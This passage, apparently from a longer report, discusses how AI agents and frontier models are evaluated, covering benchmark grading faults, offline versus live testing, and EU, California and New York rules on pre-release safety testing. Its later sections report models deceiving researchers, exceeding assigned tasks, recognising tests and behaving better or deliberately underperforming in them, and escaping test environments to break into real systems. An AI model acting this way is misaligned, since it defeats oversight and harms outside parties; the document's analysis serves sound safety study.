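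This fault made the agents look more dangerous than they were, but other faults can hide abilities. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, partly on real websites. When some of those sites changed their layout, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section stopped working, and one leading agent's score in that section came out 28 percentage points too low. A product team might pass over a good model because of an error like this. In a safety test it could be much worse, because the developer might release a model without noticing what it can do.

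Teams can find some of these faults by testing systems that ought to fail, such as one that returns nothing and one that prints everything it finds in the database. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the second would have passed the same 38% as the do-nothing agent, because it also leaves the database unchanged. It would have passed another 2% because those tasks only required the right text to appear somewhere in the answer. Zhu and colleagues also advise looking into odd results, such as every agent failing an easy task, which may mean the task is impossible.

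It's hard to say whether companies' private tests are better or worse than public benchmarks. A shop can base its test on its own policy and real customers' requests, which few public benchmarks can match. But a popular benchmark has many users who may notice if its grader is broken, while the engineer who wrote the shop's test may be its only user.

### Do offline scores predict results in use?

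Even a valid test may not predict whether a change will help users. Replit, a company whose agent builds apps from plain-English descriptions, first tried to raise its score on SWE-bench, which measures how well agents fix issues in existing software, but its users mostly wanted to build their own ideas from scratch. James Austin, a Replit engineer, told MLOps Community that the team realised it was building things that were easy to measure but not necessarily important.

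Replit then developed its own test with Georgian, an investment firm. In the test, described in *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a description of an app, based on apps that Replit's customers have built, and chooses how to build it. A second agent opens the result in a browser and tries to use it, for example by making a booking. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first try 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42%. No open-weight model exceeded 12%, although some did well on SWE-bench, so SWE-bench scores were a poor guide to how well these models could build an app.

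Models have improved a lot since. Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that by May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was passing 87.8% of tasks that involved building an app from scratch, and GPT-5.5 was passing 86.5%. These tasks differ from the paper's full set, so the gain can't be measured exactly. As the best models approach 100%, the test will become less useful for choosing between them unless Replit adds harder tasks.

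ViBench's grader agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. Small errors add up, though, because an app has to pass every step to count as correct. If errors were independent, about 10% of ten-step checks would contain at least one. More importantly, agreement with experts on whether a booking form works doesn't show that a higher-scoring version of the agent will make Replit's customers more successful.

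The published accounts are vague on that question. According to the description of the conference talk at Anthropic, Replit closed the gap between tests and real performance, but the description gives no figures. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own account, more cautiously reports that Replit now runs A/B tests on most changes to its agent because it has seen enough updates do well in controlled tests and then make real users' behaviour worse. Replit also uses ViBench as a check before release, about ten times a week according to Vaezipoor, whose firm invests in Replit. None of these accounts reports how often the two methods agreed.

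Results in use can be ambiguous too. If Replit's agent starts working for longer, it may be doing more for the customer or it may be stuck in a loop. If it costs less to run, it may have become more efficient or it may have stopped doing something useful. Replit therefore also groups records of failed sessions by what went wrong. This once revealed a small but growing problem in new project setup that the averages had hidden.

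METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested AI agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. A score based only on whether the code worked would have overstated how useful the agents were.

A company that runs both offline tests and A/B tests could measure how well the first predict the second by recording, for every change to its system, the difference in the offline score and the difference in the A/B test. But companies usually release only the changes that did well offline, which makes the record misleading. Suppose 20 changes pass the offline test and 14 of them help users. If 70% of the rejected changes would have helped too, the offline test is no better than choosing changes at random. To find out how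 many would have helped, the company would sometimes have to try a rejected change on a few users, which it should do only where a bad result would be harmless.

### Does testing each change help?

Commey's experiment with prompts comes closest to testing this directly. Besides the fall from 26 correct answers to 9, it shows how much the best prompt depended on the task and the model. The prompt with the most elaborate general instructions raised Qwen 2.5 from 4 to 30 passes out of 30 on data extraction, but lowered it from 26 to 16 when it had to cite sources. The generic rules that badly hurt Qwen's citations seemed to help the other model, Llama 3, which went from 19 to 22, though a gain that small could be chance.

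These figures also roughly show how much a team could gain by testing. Across all three kinds of task, Qwen passed 50 of 90 cases with the original prompt and 65 with the elaborate one. If a team had tested all five prompts and kept the best one for each task, Qwen would have passed 79. Llama passed 68 with the elaborate prompt and would have passed 75 with the best prompt for each task. The gains from choosing are somewhat too high because the same cases were used to pick the prompts and to score them.

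The experiment doesn't show that the team needed a formal test, because it didn't include anyone checking by hand. After Qwen's pass rate on citations fell to 30%, a person who tried five requests would have seen two or more failures about 97% of the time, compared with about 13% before the change. An informal check would have been enough, provided that someone thought to check citations after changing the prompt for another reason. A stored test helps here mainly because it checks every feature each time, including those nobody thought to check.

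*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) offers a different kind of evidence that repeated changes don't always help. In the study, language models revised their own work over 12 turns in tasks involving ideas, code and mathematics. After the first few turns, vague requests to "improve it" often stopped helping or made correct answers wrong. More specific requests reliably changed the quality they were aimed at. The study tested models revising single answers, not teams revising products, but a team that keeps adjusting a prompt because it could be better may have the same problem. If the team scored each version, it would at least know when to go back to an earlier one.

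### How to test evaluation itself

None of these studies compares teams that use formal evals with teams that don't, which is what the practitioners are arguing about. A trial could do this by giving many small teams the same job, such as building the shop's refund agent, with the same model, budget and deadline. Half the teams, chosen at random, would have to write and use a stored set of tests. The others could spend those hours as they liked, for example using the product or reading its logs. Refund staff would then grade every agent on requests that no team had seen, without knowing which team had built it.

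The trial should continue after the first release. Halfway through, the organisers could change the refund policy and replace the model, since advocates say evals are most useful when something changes. They would also need to count serious mistakes separately, because an agent with a high average score could still pay the wrong customer.

Such a trial would be expensive. If teams' success rates had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for reasons other than evals, detecting a five-point benefit from evals would take about 63 teams in each group, and detecting a ten-point benefit would take about 16. METR's experience suggests that teams that believe in evals might refuse to take part if they could end up in the group without them, and that some teams in that group would write tests anyway. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), an interview study, practitioners often kept test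 cases as a list in a shared document. Allowing such lists would make the two groups more alike, but a comparison group without them would be unlike most real teams.

A company that already has evals could run an easier experiment. It would run them on every low-risk change, but a coin toss would decide whether the engineers saw the results before deciding whether to release it. An A/B test would show whether each released change was good or bad. Suppose one change in ten is bad, and engineers who see the results stop 80% of the bad ones. Bad releases would fall from 10% of changes to 2%, and the company would need about 135 changes in each group to detect this reliably. A team that makes one change every working day would need just over a year.

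This experiment would show only whether test results improve release decisions. Both groups of changes would come from engineers who had already written the tests, so if writing them made the engineers think harder about what the product should do, the experiment would miss that benefit. A company also shouldn't hide the results of safety tests this way, because the harm from a single bad release could far outweigh the value of the experiment.

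## What frontier developers test before release and what the law requires

A shop whose AI agent pays a wrong refund can correct the payment and change the prompt. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, its developer can't undo the harm by releasing a better version. Most arguments for lighter evaluation depend on a team hearing about failures from users, fixing them before they do much damage and bearing most of the harm itself. A team can reasonably expect this with a refund agent, but not with the worst things a general-purpose model could do.

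### Why feedback after release is not enough

*Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper published by OpenAI, gives three reasons the most capable models pose a special problem. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to prevent people with access to a model from misusing it, and it is hard to stop a model's abilities from spreading.

Raindrop's method of giving a new version to a few users and watching for frustration would do little about such dangers. Someone who gets good instructions for making a weapon won't be frustrated, so the first clear sign of trouble might be an attack. The developer could then close the account but couldn't take back the instructions. Monitoring is more useful against harms that start small or build up slowly. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

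The developer also bears only part of the loss. Suppose one new model in 1,000 would make possible an attack that costs $10 billion, of which the developer would lose $100 million through lawsuits and lost customers. A $2 million test would catch half of these models. The test would prevent an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 million to society, which is more than its price, but only $50,000 of that loss would fall on the developer. These invented figures leave out the cost of delaying a release, which makes the test even less attractive to the company. Many people at these companies care about more than profit, but a developer that tests thoroughly may still lose customers to one that doesn't.

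The same calculation is also a reason not to test every model equally. If the chance of such an attack were one in a million, the test would prevent an expected loss of only $5,000, even counting everyone's losses. A law therefore has to specify which models need thorough testing and how thorough it should be.

### Who has to evaluate under European law

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (red teaming). A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. According to *Recital 114*, which explains the purpose of these duties, companies should evaluate a model particularly before they first put it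 on the market.

The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules said they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

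A shop that builds a refund agent on someone else's model would not normally have these duties. Other parts of the Act cover "high-risk" AI systems. However, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for some of these systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028.

Article 55 doesn't specify what a good evaluation looks like. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. A company can sign the Code to help show that it complies with the Act, or it can comply another way. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

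Companies that sign must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and humans losing control of a model. They must also look for other systemic risks their model might create.

The Code has two levels of evaluation. In the lighter one, the company runs tests throughout a model's life, including during training. These tests may be automated and need not meet the full standard. The company chooses when to run them, for instance after a certain amount of training or before giving more people access, and has to justify its choice.

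The company does the full assessment before release. It identifies the risks, analyses each one with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risks again.

A company must also repeat the full assessment if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, new tools, a different use or a serious incident could all be reasons. So could the discovery that an earlier test was misleading, even if the model hasn't changed. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

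A company updating its assessment can keep any parts that are still appropriate. If it gives a model access to a web browser, for example, it may need new tests of cyberattacks but be able to keep its analysis of how an attacker would obtain dangerous materials. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the EU at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed.

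### How the Code describes rigour

The full assessment must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which Samwald and colleagues divide into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They add requirements about how testers bring out a model's abilities, who the testers are and how much time the testers get.

| Part of the evaluation | What the Code calls for |
|---|---|
| Internal validity: are the results accurate within the test? | Evidence such as large enough samples, repeated runs and test questions kept out of training |
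| External validity: do they predict behaviour outside it? | Evidence such as a record of how the test differs from real conditions |
| Reproducibility: can others get the same results? | Evidence such as shared data, code and methods |
| Elicitation: did the testers bring out what the model can do? | At least as much skill as the relevant attackers have, and tools like those the model will have in use |
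| People and time | Experts in testing and in the risk itself, with at least 20 business days in most cases |
| Independence | Outside evaluators as well as the company's own, with exceptions |

The list largely matches good advice to product teams, except that elicitation matters far more when users may include skilled attackers. Where appropriate, testers should also have a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because if they tested only the public version, they might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

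The Code doesn't set a minimum number of cases or a maximum margin of error. The same figures would hardly suit both a multiple-choice test and a study of whether a model helps people carry out a laboratory task. But without figures, a company and a regulator can disagree about whether a sample was "large enough". The required standard also changes over time, because the Code defines the "state of the art" as going beyond current best practice.

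Companies also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four main risks, a company defines measurable levels of danger, including at least one its model has not reached, and explains which levels it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case, for example, its testers missed some of what the model can do. It may release the model only if the risks are acceptable by these criteria. This rule settles what to do with a bad score, a question P15's colleagues couldn't answer, though a company can still choose lenient levels.

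The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can check the company's reasoning. It receives a report on each model with the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five examples can show what a test was like but little about how well it worked. Even if the grader marked all five correctly, it could have been wrong on up to about 45% of the rest. The office can ask for more examples, and would need many more to check a grader's accuracy.

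### When a similar model gets lighter treatment

The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, because repeating every test on a slightly cheaper version of an existing model might reveal little. The company decides this separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify for lighter requirements on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

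The reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must know enough about how the reference model works and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
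- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small gain that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's behaviour or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

If the model qualifies for a particular risk, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks, so a new model doesn't qualify just because it resembles an old one. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

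The benchmark condition is hard to apply because scores vary by chance. If a company compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks, the new model will score higher on about half of them by chance, and it will score higher on at least one in all but about one in 1,000 comparisons. The outcome therefore depends largely on how big an increase the company counts as negligible. If it allows too much, several small increases could add up to a large one over successive models. The Code limits this by requiring any newer reference model to have had its own full assessment.

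Allowing models from before July 2025 to serve as references is harder to defend, because some may never have had an assessment of this standard. Allowing them makes more sense if years of use have revealed no serious harm, although perhaps no one has tried the worst misuse yet. The condition about other differences also covers only differences the company knows about. A new model could be no more capable than the old one but more willing to deceive its users, and a company that hadn't tested for deception might not notice.

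### How the EU can enforce its rules

On 2 August 2026, a year after these duties began, the Commission gained powers to enforce them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most advanced models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies, so he has seen the process from their side. He describes the office as very cooperative before August but says it now expects companies to have prepared.

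The office may not have enough staff to repeat many evaluations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 people for the office's AI safety unit. Days before the new powers began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. A small team can still examine a company's evidence and test a few models, but it will depend heavily on what companies tell it.

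### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

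SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the tests or require outside evaluation. A company with a weak framework can comply by describing it honestly and sticking to it. These descriptions make it easier for outsiders to compare companies and notice broken promises. But punishing companies for breaking promises without setting a minimum also gives them a reason to promise less.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it much closer to California's law. The amended act relies mainly on disclosure and was due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

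A company covered by all three laws could write one framework for them. OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company's practices fit both California's law and the EU Code. However, only the European rules give a regulator a detailed standard of rigour to apply.

### What triggers testing under company policies

Frontier developers had their own safety policies before these laws. Some used growth in "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for more efficient methods, to decide when to test. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements from methods such as fine-tuning. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies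 have since revised their policies.

A fixed multiple is easy to check and hard to dispute when a deadline is close. But a model can also become more dangerous without more training, if someone gives it better tools or more computing time for each answer. OpenAI's April 2025 policy relied more on judgment. It covered every new frontier model the company planned to release, and existing models if a change in how people could use them made the earlier report unreliable. This rule was more flexible, but the company would retest an existing model only if it noticed that a change mattered.

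The results determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards even during development. That makes sense for risks that don't depend on a public release, such as a model escaping human control or someone stealing it.

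An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require. The company's top leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. One way to meet the EU Code is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. That executive has less to lose from a delayed release but still depends on the company for their salary.

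OpenAI has kept this policy separate from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties. According to that framework, the older policy may go further than the law and doesn't depend on the law's thresholds for computing power. The policy can therefore cover a dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train. But a regulator can enforce only the legal duties, and OpenAI can change the rest of its policy when it likes.

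### Two tests of OpenAI's safety testing

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models. According to people familiar with the work, testers were given six months for GPT-4, but some now had only days for a new model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

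Automation can cut the time needed to run a set of test questions from weeks to an afternoon, with no loss of rigour. But it saves less time when testers are looking for dangers nobody has thought of, because they have to try something, study the result and decide what to try next. The discovery two months into testing GPT-4 was probably of this kind. The EU Code, published in July 2025, calls for open-ended testing as well as standard tests. Its figure of 20 business days is much longer than the few days some testers described.

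In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after testing because, the company confirmed, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

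This case is rare public evidence that safety tests can change a decision. It also contrasts with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released despite some testers' doubts. But outsiders can't tell from the news reports how the tests worked, how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the passing standard beforehand.

Holding back this model was also easier than some future decisions may be. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it had a new product to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or opens apps without permission, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait. It would face a harder choice with a model that customers loved but that could help a few people make weapons, especially if a competitor had just released something better.

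### Are imperfect safety tests worth having?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that people build many safety evals because they feel they must do something. He judges proposed evals by four criteria and says many fail all of them.

He first asks whether anyone can rigorously measure the ability or effect in question. Testers can study some abilities in a laboratory, but no test of a model alone can capture its effect on the economy, which also depends on how society uses the model. He wants evals to be simple because every arbitrary design choice gives the designer another chance to get the result they wanted.

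Ngo also wants a test to be informative across a wide range of ability levels. A test that shows only whether a model has crossed one line gives little information about models far below or above it. The ability tested should also be clearly worrying. Ngo thinks hacking and deception meet this standard, but that the ability to automate AI research worries only people who already fear an AI catastrophe. The EU Code now lists that ability as a possible source of systemic risk, so this example may be out of date.

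Finally, the result should lead to a useful response. Safety evals are supposed to give people an agreed point at which to act, but often nobody has worked out what they should do then. Ngo expects new models, demonstrations and near-disasters to prompt more action than evals do. He still supports work on evals and offers his criteria to help people choose better ones.

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues for measuring AI systems even if the measurements are imperfect. He accepts that scores are hard to interpret, because a model may have seen the questions in training, small changes in setup can alter the result, and a score of 90% may be excellent or merely good. But he thinks ignoring evaluations is as foolish as trusting them completely. Policymakers have to make decisions about AI anyway, and without evaluations they often make them with no evidence.

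Ngo is mostly advising researchers, who could spend their time improving a test or planning how to act on its result, while Manheim is mostly addressing policymakers, who have to use whatever evidence exists. Both agree that action is needed. Manheim writes that information is formally worthless if it changes nobody's behaviour, and he sees safety frameworks and regulation as a slow solution to that problem. The Code goes some way towards meeting Ngo's last criterion by making a company's decision to release depend on whether the risks are acceptable.

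Manheim argues that even a bad evaluation gives some information, especially to people who understand what it measures. That is true when a model fails a crude test, but he goes too far if he means that a bad test is always better than none. If the model passes, an executive who doesn't understand the test's limits may release it with more confidence than before, and might have been more careful with no test. A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance to treat failing a crude test as a warning and never to treat passing one as grounds for release.

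### Models that recognise tests

A safety test can also give misleading results if the model detects the test and behaves differently. Samwald and colleagues include this in their definition of deception, giving the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does badly. Companies that sign the Code must try to minimise the problem, but it hasn't gone away. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

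Running more test cases doesn't correct the error that arises when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers who run 1,000 cases should expect one failure instead of ten. If they run 100,000, they will get a precise estimate of 0.1%, which is still ten times too low. A statistical upper limit on failures is just as misleading, since it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

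If a model recognises a test, that doesn't prove it would behave badly elsewhere. Researchers can suppress the internal activity linked to recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as they did in the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can also make their tests more like real work and keep checking behaviour after release.

### Tests that cause harm

Making tests more realistic can make them more dangerous. To learn whether an agent can break into a computer network, testers have to give it working tools and a reason to use them. If the barrier around the test fails, the agent may attack someone else's computers.

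In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that the systems were real. A model's belief that it is in a test can therefore lead it to cause real harm, as well as make harmful behavior harder to detect.

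In these cases, outsiders were harmed before any release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented the harm. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the EU's new powers, says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Companies that sign the Code agree to isolate unreleased models from other systems and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about the model's role.

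A developer can get much of the realism it needs from copies of real websites and records of past work, without a live connection. Before starting a dangerous test, it should have someone try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, rather than rely on telling the model that nothing there is real.
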